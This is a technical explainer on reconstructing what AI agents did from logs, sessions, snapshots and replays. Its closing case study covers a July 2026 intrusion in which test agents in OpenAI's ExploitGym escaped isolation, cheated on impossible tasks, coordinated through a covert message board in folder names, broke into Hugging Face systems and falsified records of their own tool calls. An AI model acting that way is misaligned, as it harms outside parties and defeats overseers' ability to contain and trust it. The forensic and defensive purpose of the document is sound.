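A session ID was also weak evidence that two requests came from the same caller. Alexander notes that MCP's Python library looked up sessions by ID alone and didn't check that the caller had created the session. Another user with valid credentials and a leaked session ID could take it over.

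Alexander used an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP projects to find out how many servers depended on sessions. In 90% of the projects, the application's code didn't refer to the session ID, and only 2.5% stored application data under it. The figures are approximate because a language model classified the projects. They also count projects rather than traffic, so a few large services could account for many of the calls that relied on sessions.

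### What changed in July 2026

The current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, removes the handshake and the session ID. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's supported features. The proposal to remove the handshake also required the client's name, but in the final change log, clients only "SHOULD" identify themselves. A request without a name is therefore allowed and isn't by itself a sign of tampering.

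| What the investigator wants to know | November 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Which client program made the call? | look for the handshake with the same session ID | look in the request itself, if the client gave its name |
| Which calls belong together? | the session ID may help, but its scope varies | a trace ID or another shared identifier may help |
| Did a dropped connection cancel the work? | the server shouldn't assume so | yes, if the client was receiving a streamed response |
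| How does a user's answer reach the server? | in a separate message | in a second copy of the original call |

The new rule on dropped connections can change the outcome of an action. Suppose a client asks a tool server to delete 40 files and the connection fails partway through a streamed response. Under the 2025 rules, the server shouldn't have treated the dropped connection as a cancellation, so it may well have deleted all 40. Under the current rules, the server must treat it as a cancellation and should stop as soon as practical, perhaps after 17 files. Under either version, the investigator has to check what happened to each file.

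The new way of asking for confirmation can make one deletion look like two. The log contains two calls to `delete_folder` with different request IDs, but the first only returned a confirmation question. An investigator can recognise this pattern if the log includes the result type. One advantage is that the second call contains both the folder's path and the answer. In the 2025 version, the answer came in a separate request, which could reach a different machine from the one that sent the question.

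A tool server can still keep state between calls. Model Context Protocol recommends doing this with a *handle*, an identifier that a tool returns and the model includes in later calls. In Alexander's example, a shopping tool creates a basket and returns a `basket_id`, which the model uses to add items and check out. A tool for archiving folders could similarly return a job ID and require it for every copy and deletion.

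If the server logs the arguments, a handle can be better evidence than a session ID. All the calls with the archiving job's ID belong to the same job, and the ID also appears in the operator's transcript, so an investigator can use it to match the server's log to the transcript. Session IDs travelled in HTTP headers, outside the text the model received, so the transcript might not contain them.

A handle identifies the job or object but not the caller. Alexander describes a main agent that gives the same `basket_id` to several other agents so they can add items to one order. An investigator could use the handle to group the additions but not to tell which agent made each one. On a server that doesn't check credentials, anyone with the handle can use it. Nwodo and Garg therefore recommend logging the handle's owner and whether the server found the caller authorized to use it.

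Nwodo and Garg also recommend that each request produce its own lasting audit record. The record should include the chain of identities behind the call, the tool's name, the arguments with sensitive values hidden, the result and the trace ID. Where it matters, the record should also include the version of the data, so that someone can tell months later which revision was the "latest" at the time. Gateways should log the calls they refuse, because the tool server never receives them. Nwodo and Garg illustrate their advice with an invented company that has about 50 tool servers, so it's a proposal for good practice and not evidence of what companies record.

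Logs will probably contain both kinds of request for some time. InfoQ (2026) describes how a company can run a stateless service alongside its old one while it moves features across and lets active sessions finish. On release day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said that support was still being added across Claude products. An investigator can tell which rules apply from the protocol version in each request. According to Zuplo, the server must ignore any session ID in a request under the new version, so the ID isn't evidence that a session existed.

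### When statelessness helps and when it hinders

Statelessness helps most when some records are missing. Suppose each log entry has a 90% chance of surviving, independently of the others. An investigator then has a 90% chance of being able to understand a self-contained delete request, because only its own entry has to survive. If the request's meaning depended on three earlier requests, all four entries would have to survive, and the chance would fall to 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

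To get this benefit, the service has to log the arguments as well as the operation. The request should also identify the object by something that doesn't change, such as an internal ID or a version number. For a model API, a late request can make up for lost earlier ones if the harness hasn't condensed or altered the history.

Statelessness hinders an investigation when the main problem is finding all the actions of one run. This is hardest when several agents share a credential and their requests contain no trace ID or handle. A session ID would help only if the client used a separate session for each run, which many MCP clients didn't do. Without any of these identifiers, the best evidence is usually the operator's transcript, especially if the harness saved the storage company's request IDs.

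## Stateful sessions: when a request's meaning depends on what came before

Suppose the archiving agent had deleted the folder from a command line instead of through the storage company's web API. It might have sent `cd /reports/2019` to move into that folder, then `rm -r drafts` to delete the "drafts" folder inside it. The log entry for the second command would be accurate, but it would look the same for a drafts folder anywhere on the system. To tell which one the agent deleted, an investigator would have to know which folder the session was in when the command ran.

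This is a *stateful session*, a series of requests whose meaning depends on context that the server or environment keeps between them. Let $s_{t-1}$ be the state just before request $t$, and let $r_t$ be the request. The environment produces a response $y_t$ and a new state $s_t$:

$$(s_t, y_t) = f(s_{t-1}, r_t)$$

To work out what request 50 did, the investigator needs the state before it, $s_{49}$. If nobody saved that state, the investigator can only rebuild it by starting from an earlier known state and applying every later change in order. This includes changes made by other users, and it requires any clock readings or random numbers that affected the result.

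A lost record can therefore make later records misleading. If the `cd /reports/2019` entry is missing and the last surviving move is `cd /reports/2018`, the investigator would conclude that the agent deleted the 2018 drafts, and nothing in the remaining entries would reveal the mistake.

Agents send many requests whose meaning depends on what came before. "Click at (640, 380)" may press "Archive" or "Delete", depending on the page and its scroll position. "Run the previous command again" can't be understood without knowing the previous command, which may also have a different effect the second time. "Continue" approves a deletion if the model has just asked whether to delete 40 files, but only tells the model to keep writing if it paused halfway through a summary.

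The usual checks also miss some state. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) made two copies of a simulated file system, one of which didn't record the session's current folder. Both copies passed the test suite's check of visible state, but the same command then created a file in a subfolder in the full copy and in the top-level folder in the other.

### Conversations held by the model's supplier

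With OpenAI's Responses API, a harness can resend the whole conversation each time or let OpenAI store it. If OpenAI stores it, each request needs only the new text and the ID of the model's last response, in a field called `previous_response_id`. In an example from OpenAI's *Conversation state*, the first request is "Tell me a joke." and the second is "Explain why this is funny." The operator's log of the second request contains that sentence and the ID, but not the joke.

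An investigator can rebuild the conversation by following the pointers back. Sorting the requests by time is less reliable because a program can continue from the same response more than once, creating branches with separate histories.

Even the full chain doesn't show which instructions the model had at each point. A developer message in the first request stays in the history, but the API's separate `instructions` field applies only to the request that contains it. Suppose the firm's harness put "never delete originals" in that field in the first request and left it out of later ones. The rule would appear in the rebuilt chain, but the model wouldn't have received it when it produced the delete call.

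By default, OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days, or longer if the operator attaches them to a stored conversation. The operator can also turn storage off. A request that points to a response the API can't find gets the error `previous_response_not_found`, according to OpenAI's *WebSocket Mode*. Once the stored responses are gone, the investigator needs the operator's own copy of every turn, with the response IDs, pointers and instructions. If the operator loses a turn, the investigator can't recover it from later requests. OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in a chain as input, so the investigator can use the token count for a late request to roughly check whether the rebuilt history is the right length.

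### Encrypted summaries

Long conversations may not remain readable even while the run continues. OpenAI's servers can shorten a conversation when it passes a length set by the operator, a process called *compaction*. The result includes an encrypted item that carries the important context forward. OpenAI describes this item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". A harness that sends the history itself may then drop everything before the latest encrypted item, so its later requests contain that item instead of the earlier tool calls.

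According to an older version of OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, one form of compaction keeps the user's messages word for word and replaces the model's messages, tool calls and results with a single encrypted item. If this still holds, the employee's instruction to "keep the originals" would remain readable, but the agent's record of which folders it had already copied would not.

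When a harness writes its own summary in plain text, an investigator can read it and see what was left out. If the summary is an encrypted item, the operator could send it back to the model and ask what it contains, but the answer would be new output and might be wrong. The operator therefore has to save the full text before each compaction and record where in the run the summary replaced it.

Compaction can also hide a change of tool server. OpenAI's automatic compaction records an MCP server that the operator has connected by its label, and the next request supplies the current address and credentials. The label "archive-tools" could therefore refer to one machine before compaction and another afterwards, so the operator should log the address with every request.

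### Browser sessions

When an agent uses a website through a browser, the transcript may contain only "click at (640, 380)" and a screenshot. The browser turns the click into a more specific request to the website, such as one to delete folder 8841, and sends a *cookie* with it. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser and gets back with each later request. It often contains a session ID, which the site uses to look up who has logged in and what they were doing.

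The site's log may therefore identify the folder when the transcript doesn't. But once the session expires, the site may delete the state stored under the session's ID, and the ID in an old log entry may no longer be traceable to an account.

A screenshot captures only part of a page's state. The page may change between the screenshot and the click, and two pages that look identical can run different code when someone presses the button. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), a paper on training agents to use graphical interfaces, describes a more thorough method, which saves the container the browser runs in, including the browser's memory and the data held by the page's JavaScript. Restoring the copy closes the browser's network connections, and the paper warns that its checks don't prove the restored state is fully equivalent to the saved one. The copy also contains nothing from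 the website's servers, so a restored browser could show a "Delete" button for a folder that no longer exists.

Most investigations could be done with less. The harness can save the page's address, a screenshot taken just before the click, and the button's label and internal ID. It should also save a hash of the session cookie, which the site can match to its own records. Storing the cookie itself in a log would be risky because it works as a credential.

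### Code sandboxes

Many agents write and run code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. Suppose an agent sets `target = "/reports/2019"` in a Python session there at 14:01, then runs `shutil.rmtree(target)` at 14:05 to delete that folder. The log of the 14:05 call contains the variable's name but not the path. If the code had read the path from a file, even a complete log of the code wouldn't contain the path.

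A sandbox's state consists of its files and the memory of its running programs, and *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that the two depend on each other. Some agent software undoes changes by restoring only the files, so the programs' memory no longer matches them. In the example, `target` could still contain a path that no longer exists. An investigator who finds that a harness restored files during a run should check whether it also restarted the programs.

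Sandbox state can disappear quickly. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a container expires after 20 minutes without use, and OpenAI then permanently discards its data, keeping only a snapshot of its metadata. In the July 2026 intrusion, container resets also erased the record of some of the agents' activity.

An operator who acts within the 20 minutes can download the files. But any operation on the container, including retrieving it, resets its last-active time, so the time of the agent's last use has to come from the operator's log.

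A container ID shows whether two calls could have shared a variable. In automatic mode, OpenAI's service may reuse an active container or create a new one, and each call's output includes the ID. But an ID in the conversation doesn't prove that the container still existed. In the forum thread *Container ids referenced in Completions conversations are retained*, a user reports "not found" errors caused by a conversation that still referred to a deleted container.

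*Planarian* (2026) describes software that saves a single snapshot of an agent's local and remote state so that users can restore it. A simpler measure would be to have the deletion tool log the final path it receives. The investigator could then find `/reports/2019` in the log without rebuilding the Python session.

### Memory that outlasts a run

Some agents keep notes for later runs. A note from three weeks earlier, such as "the firm deletes originals after archiving", could explain the 14:05 deletion even though the employee's request contained nothing like it.

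Short notes can considerably affect an agent's choices. In Hagar's experiment on citations, a note expressing a preference for a publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources, even though the search results stayed the same. The experiment didn't test deletions, but it's a good reason to check an agent's memory when the transcript doesn't explain an action.

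The storage company's log contains nothing about these notes. The transcript contains a note if the harness records the full prompt, or if the agent opened the note with a tool. The current memory file isn't a safe substitute, because the agent may have edited the note since, or the harness may not have selected it for that run. The operator needs to save the note's text as the model received it, its earlier versions, and the ID of the run that wrote each version.

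The last of these matters most if an attacker planted the note, because the cause then lies in an earlier run that may have looked harmless. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers, mostly on agent security, and found that protecting the integrity of persistent memory was one of the weaker areas.

### Snapshots and lost records

Suppose an agent changes the state of a session 200 times, and each record of a change has a 99% chance of surviving, independently of the others. The chance that all of them survive is

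$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

A log that keeps 99% of its records on average therefore has only a 13% chance of supporting a complete reconstruction from the start.

An investigator can start from a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the state at one moment, instead of from the beginning. If the operator saves one every 20 steps, the chance of having all the records between two consecutive snapshots is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. To reconstruct the state after step 137 without snapshots, an investigator needs 137 records, and the chance of having them all is 25%. With the snapshot from step 120, the investigator needs only 17, and the chance is 84%.

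The chance that all 200 records survive is still 13%, but a lost record now affects only its own stretch. On average, about eight of the ten stretches will be complete. To give each stretch a 95% chance of being complete, the operator would need a snapshot every five steps. These figures assume that the snapshots themselves survive.

In practice, records also tend to be lost in clusters, as when a container reset wipes out an hour of them. For the same average loss, this raises the chance of a complete run above 13%, but a damaged run will usually have a much larger gap.

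Snapshots can also show that a log is incomplete. The investigator applies the 20 recorded changes to one snapshot and compares the result with the next snapshot. If the result contains the 2019 folder but the later snapshot doesn't, either the log is missing a deletion or something outside the session removed the folder. The investigator then knows what changed and between which two steps, though not who did it.

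None of this works if the snapshot omits part of the state. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a test in which researchers restored each saved state five times and compared the copies' hashes. All 144 checks passed, and the method caught all 45 errors the researchers deliberately introduced. But the paper notes that this kind of check can't detect state missing from the snapshot. For example, five copies that all omitted the current folder would still match.

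### Agents that act at the same time

Applying changes in order is harder when several agents share the same state. Suppose two agents use one terminal. Agent A sends `cd /reports/2018` and then `rm -r drafts`. Agent B sends `cd /reports/2019`. If B's command ran between A's two, A deleted the 2019 drafts, but neither agent's transcript would show this, even though both are complete and in the right order.

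In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a way to order events without relying on clocks. Event $a$ *happened before* event $b$, written $a \to b$, if one of these is true:

- The same process did both, and did $a$ first.
- $a$ is the sending of a message, and $b$ is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from $a$ to $b$.

If neither event happened before the other, they are *concurrent*, and these rules don't determine their order. B's command is concurrent with both of A's, so there are three possible orders, and in one of them A deletes the wrong drafts. With ten actions by each agent, there are 184,756 possible orders, although most differ only in ways that don't affect the result.

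A single message between A and B can establish whose command came first. If B sent A a message after running its `cd` command, and A waited for that message before sending its own command, then B's command came first and A deleted the 2018 drafts as intended. The parent IDs in a trace provide links of this kind. They show that one event could have influenced another, but not that it did.

The easiest solution is to have the shared resource number the actions as it carries them out. A terminal that runs one command at a time can give each command a sequence number, and the investigator can read the order from those numbers. If the agents share several systems, each system's numbers show only the order of actions on that system, and the investigator has to connect the separate sequences through messages or well-synchronised clocks.

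### Replaying a run and running it again

With a good record, an operator can *replay* a run by executing the harness's code again with the recorded model responses and tool results instead of making new calls. A *rerun* starts the agent on the same task with a live model and live tools.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for a faithful replay. The task, code and settings must be the same as before. The software must behave the same way given the same state and inputs. The record must contain every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the state. Before returning a recorded result, the replay must check that the request matches the one recorded at that point.

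An operator can meet these conditions without access to the storage company's systems. The replay then shows what the harness did with the responses it received, but it can't show what was in the company's storage or whether those responses were true.

A rerun can go differently even with identical inputs. Computers round the results of decimal calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A supplier's servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can affect how the calculations run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models vary for these reasons even when *temperature*, the setting for how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, is zero. A tiny difference can change one token, which can change the next tool call and everything after it. The same paper found that a model on a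 local machine repeated exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

Conditions also change between runs. The folder is no longer there to delete, and the supplier may have updated the model. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds that recorded tool results aren't enough if the model runs live, because the agent may make a call that has no recorded result.

Reruns can still show how an agent tends to behave. If an operator runs the archiving task 20 times in a test copy and the agent deletes the originals in 14 of those runs, the operator has good reason to fix the instructions. But that result is weak evidence about what the agent deleted on the day in question.

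### What record-and-replay systems have shown

Some systems described as "record and replay" don't preserve evidence. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) presents one that records successful work so that agents can reuse it on similar tasks. The system deliberately lets the model vary its output and doesn't aim for an exact replay.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a system for testing repairs. The system records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer can then replay a failed run up to a chosen point and run new code from there. In the case of the missing folder, the firm could check whether a new approval rule would have blocked the recorded delete call. It should run this test in a sandbox in case the rule fails.

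Chawla and Koul tested *Chronicle* on six small incidents, including the deletion of a production file. In all six, its tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired code, 82 of which affected its behaviour on the recorded inputs. The tests caught 51 of those 82, and in the other 31 the code still blocked the harmful action. When every call returned its recorded result instead, the tests caught none of the changes, because the changed code never ran.

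These results show that a recorded incident can become a useful test. They are much weaker evidence that *Chronicle* could reconstruct a real incident, because it was tested on incidents built for the paper, with a simulated model. *Chronicle* also doesn't capture tool calls that run in parallel, and it can miss a change in the order of calls if the number of each kind stays the same. Its replay may be wrong if a tool depends on something outside its recorded input, such as a database.

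*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder intended for audits. It saves each run as a folder of files that the operator can sign. Only two of its five replay modes run anything again. The "exact" mode only reports whether the run has the fixed software environment and random seeds that an exact repeat would need. The "mocked" mode reruns the recorded command with recorded model and tool results. By default, it stops with an error if the agent makes a call that has no recorded response or leaves a recorded response unused. This is the right default for an investigation, because a replay that continued past a mismatch could appear to reconstruct events that never happened.

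At its default recording level, NovaFabric stores some tool results only as hashes. An investigator can check a copy obtained elsewhere against the hash, but the software can't replay a result from its hash. An earlier evaluation of the system, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), found that runs averaged 76 KB and exposed a gap in what the system captured that had produced no warning. Seyedkazemi Ardebili says replay of recorded tool results came after that evaluation and nobody has yet tested it in the same way.

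Liu and Lu provide the best evidence on how much a matching replay proves. They took 71 failed agent runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and reran the agents' recorded code in fresh copies of AppWorld without calling a model. When they restored the original settings as far as they could reconstruct them, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched.

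Most of the 26 extra matches had differed from the originals only in printed text about when login tokens expired. The other four had the same printed output and test results as the originals but different data in the phone app's database. An investigator who compared only transcripts would have accepted all four as faithful.

In another case, two reconstructions of the same run matched on every check and had the same database contents. Liu and Lu then sent both the same request for a password-reset code. The responses were identical, but the stored data differed because the random-number generators had been at different points. In a separate test on the same pair, a login token worked in only one reconstruction, so an attempt to add to a playlist succeeded there and failed in the other.

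The study covers one old version of one simulated environment, so it can't show how often this happens in commercial services. All 12 runs Liu and Lu tried from a second benchmark matched. But the AppWorld cases show that two systems can give the same answers and still respond differently to the next request.

### What a session ID adds

Sessions can also make some investigations easier by grouping requests that a stateless interface would leave unlinked. If the harness had started a new session for each run and the storage company had logged the session ID, the investigator could match one request and then find all the others from the same run.

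Searching the company's log by session ID could turn up actions that are missing from the transcript. If the agent started a script that deleted files within the same session, the transcript might contain only the command that started the script, while the log would list each deletion under the session ID. An investigator who searched the log only for calls that appear in the transcript would miss the deletions.

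When a request uses `previous_response_id`, OpenAI takes the earlier turns from its own stored copy, so the harness can't alter them without starting a new chain. The operator can compare that copy with the transcript for as long as it lasts.

A service can give investigators these benefits and avoid much of the difficulty of hidden state. To carry out "delete the current folder", it first has to determine which folder that is, so it can record the folder's full path and internal ID in the log entry, along with the session ID and a sequence number. The entry would then be as self-contained as one for a stateless request.

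## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, reconstructed from several sets of records

The missing-folder example involves one agent, five calls and two companies. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, about 700 agents sent thousands of commands through systems belonging to several organisations, none of which had a complete record. Several groups have since reconstructed the intrusion from different records, so comparing their accounts can show what each set of records was useful for.

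On 7 July, OpenAI began a large run of ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from the internet and from one another. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets are impossible to exploit in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet, left each other messages on OpenAI's package server, Artifactory, and took over a sandbox that another organisation was renting from Modal. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, looking for solutions to the test or details of how OpenAI scored it. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem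 connected with tests of this kind.

The timeline below combines dates from the two companies with dates from the report of an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

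| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, evening | An agent starts the main message board |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials online and posts them on the board |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | An agent gets a Hugging Face server to return data it should have kept private |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own code on a Hugging Face server |
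| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

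### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face relied on logs that the agents left on the Modal sandbox for much of its reconstruction. While its staff were stopping the intrusion, they retrieved some of these logs, worked out which commands the agents had run, and matched them to Hugging Face's own records from its API and its dataset-processing servers. The company published the results on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary, which gives a total of about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters.

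The sandbox's log was evidence of what the agents tried, and Hugging Face's log showed which attempts reached its servers. Without the sandbox's log, Hugging Face would have had to infer the agents' commands from traces on its own systems.

The total includes actions outside Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks it down by day: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. More than a quarter of the actions took place in the first two days, when the agents were mostly setting up their base and looking for a way in. An agent first got data out of Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

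The total could also be too low, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the sandbox's logs and the agents had other routes. For example, OpenAI describes an agent that obtained data from a Hugging Face API through an outside screenshot service. If such a request never passed through the sandbox, Hugging Face would have evidence of it only in its own logs.

Hugging Face used language models for most of the analysis. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff ran AI analysis agents over the whole log to build a timeline, collect signs of the intrusion that others could search for, list the credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days.

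The staff first tried commercial models, but the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company. They later used GLM-5.2 and similar models to decipher most of the encrypted code and data that the agents had sent.

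A model's work is easier to trust when it deciphers a payload than when it labels an action a decoy. A correctly deciphered payload is usually readable code, so a person can check it quickly. Whether an action was a decoy depends on what the agent intended, which a log of commands doesn't contain.

### How the two companies connected their investigations

The intrusion came from a group of agents in a test at OpenAI. On 16 July, OpenAI had not yet noticed that the agents had attacked another company, and Hugging Face didn't know which model had driven the intrusion. Hugging Face suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions.

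OpenAI had some relevant records weeks earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to reach other systems, but the on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand the board's significance at the time.

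On 20 July, OpenAI made a routine request for Hugging Face to replace credentials that its own staff had found among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials because the intruders had used them. Simon Willison, a programmer who made a timeline from OpenAI's conference talk on the incident, points out that OpenAI learned of its own role in the intrusion from this exchange.

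The matching credentials were inconclusive because people had left them on the public internet, where two unrelated intruders could have found them. The outside account and the Artifactory hostname were better evidence. An outsider would have had little reason to know or use the name of a server inside OpenAI's research network.

The companies' records had no request IDs or trace IDs in common, so the companies matched them using values that happened to appear in both. They had to talk to each other to find these values, because Hugging Face's statement of 16 July contained no credentials, account names or hostnames for OpenAI to search for in its logs.

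### The records OpenAI had

Afterwards, OpenAI had so many records that they were difficult to search. In August it was using AI to help search more than seven billion logs, according to SC Media. It also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August, studying what the agents did and why. For technical details of the break-in, they relied on the two companies' timelines. OpenAI supplied their data, and their findings partly informed OpenAI's own report, so agreement between their report and OpenAI's is weaker evidence than it might seem. Agreement between the transcripts and Hugging Face's logs is stronger evidence, because different organisations recorded them.

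The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, which the agents had built by creating folders on Artifactory and writing messages in the folder names. The copy contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of them had names beginning with "zz", a prefix the agents used to put their messages at the top of a list sorted in reverse alphabetical order.

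Most of the 1.2 million entries were file fragments, because a folder name is too short to hold a whole file. To count the files, the investigators' software grouped fragments with similar names, sorted them by index number and tried to decode the result. It identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489, and the rest were incomplete or corrupted. The investigators also counted about 63,000 other messages. Their published total of more than 70,000 messages and files includes an allowance for entries they couldn't classify.

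A separate count based on the transcripts came to about 110,000 messages. It was higher partly because it counted some messages twice. The investigators think the main reason was that the transcripts also included messages that agents tried and failed to post, for example because the messages were too long. The board contained only the messages that Artifactory accepted.

The other source was about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI found 1,196 of them by searching for ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's location followed by "zz". The rest came from an earlier, overlapping set. An unreleased research model produced 1,074 of the 1,196, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other 122. The investigators estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

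### Dating actions from the clocks that agents saw

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said recovering the individual times would take too long, so the investigators estimated them.

They looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example by running the `date` command or receiving a web server response with the time in its headers. The software checked that each time came from a real tool result, since a transcript may contain many other dates, and discarded times that didn't fit the order of events. Sometimes it also used the time of an agent's first message on the board.

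To date an action between two such moments, the investigators used *linear interpolation*, which assumes that every step in the transcript took equally long. Suppose an agent saw the time $t_a$ at entry $a$ and the time $t_b$ at entry $b$. The estimated time of entry $k$ between them is

$$\hat t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

For example, if an agent saw 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:30 at entry 260, the estimate for entry 215 is a quarter of the way between them, or 10:07:30. But if the step from entry 200 to entry 201 was a command that ran for 20 minutes, the remaining 59 steps took about ten seconds each. The true time of entry 215 would be about 10:22, so the estimate would be almost 15 minutes too early.

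The investigators extended the line beyond the first or last clock reading only if at least four nearby readings fitted it well. Otherwise they used the transcript's approximate start or end time.

They tested the method by hiding one known clock reading at a time and estimating it from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of errors were under about a minute, 99.8% were under five minutes, and the largest was about nine hours.

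These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. Clock readings tend to cluster, so a hidden reading usually had another nearby, while many ordinary actions did not. The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. In ten of these, the agent had seen a clock, and the times from the transcripts were correct to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between clock readings, and their estimated times were correct to within a few minutes. The investigators expect most errors to be small, but warn that estimates near the start or end of a transcript, or in a long stretch without a clock reading, could be off by hours.

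The estimated times are accurate enough to show that the agents first got data out of Hugging Face several hours before one of them ran code there, but not to match a single tool call to an entry in Hugging Face's log. The log averages 5.3 actions a minute on 11 July, so a window of one minute on either side of an estimated time would contain about 11 actions on average, and more when the agents were busiest. To match a call to an entry, an investigator would also need to compare the text of the commands.

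### Tracing messages to test for completeness

The investigators used the board to check whether any transcripts were missing, which the transcripts alone couldn't show. They took a random sample of 100 messages, excluding files, that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July. For each message, they had an AI agent search every transcript for the tool call that wrote it. If many of the messages had no matching tool call, that would mean some agents' transcripts were missing from the collection.

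The search found the exact tool call for 93 of the 100 messages. According to the report's text, it found the likely author of another six but not the action, which leaves one message with no author. But the report's table lists seven messages with an author but no exact action, so its rows add up to 101. One message may appear in two rows. The difference is too small to affect the result.

Wijk and colleagues conclude from this test that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. If the true share were only 95%, a random sample of 100 would contain 99 or more messages with a known author less than 4% of the time. The share of messages that can be matched to an exact action is less certain. The investigators found the action for 93 of the 100, so the true share could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%, and they put it at a bit over 90%.

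The test applies only to messages. An agent that posted hundreds of messages was much more likely to appear in the sample than one that posted two, so the collection could be missing a larger share of the agents that posted little. An agent that joined the attack without using the board would not appear at all. The agents also communicated through other channels, including other parts of Artifactory and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory, and the investigators' searches suggest that few messages went elsewhere.

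### What the first 285 transcripts missed

An earlier version of this test changed the course of the investigation. For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of the Modal sandbox or Hugging Face's internal systems. This seems a sensible way to find the agents that took part.

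The investigators sampled 100 messages from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Only three of those 15 had an author among the 285 transcripts. If the transcripts had contained half of the attack messages, a sample would have had three or fewer matches only about 2% of the time, so most of the activity appeared to be missing.

However, the search could have missed some authors. When OpenAI looked again more carefully, it found authors for six of the 15 messages. Even if the set contained half of the messages, a result of six or fewer would occur about 30% of the time, so a sample of 15 was too small to settle the question. OpenAI then took 2,000 messages, narrowed them down to about 300 that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of those to the set. Allowing for authors the search had missed, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

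The selected set was about 22% of the size of the final collection and contained only slightly more of the attack messages than a random selection of the same size would have. An agent could spend days helping others with the attack without its transcript matching the terms OpenAI had searched for. The later search worked better because its only criterion was contact with the board, and no agent could post there without contacting it.

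With the larger collection, the investigators corrected some of their earlier conclusions. They learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, was part of the names of two agents, not a stage in one of the agents' projects as they had thought. One of the two started the board, and the other later assigned work to many of the rest. The investigators also became more confident that each name on the board usually belonged to one agent, and they discovered that some agents had falsified the record of their own tool calls.

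### Container resets and messages sent after a transcript ended

Even the transcripts in the final collection had gaps. Occasionally, an agent's container was reset to an earlier state, which erased the agent's most recent activity from both its memory and its transcript. Any messages it had posted stayed on the board.

Two of the 100 sampled messages came from periods lost in this way. The same agent wrote both, and in its later reasoning it mentioned seeing messages under its own name that it didn't remember writing. Without the board, an investigator reading this agent's transcript would have had little reason to suspect a gap.

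The investigators also estimated the loss from the number and length of the resets. They first estimated that 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the board had been lost. They believe this overstates the lost activity, which they put at 3% to 4%. OpenAI had the reasons for the adjustment removed from the published report, so readers can't check it, but the lower figure fits the results of the message test.

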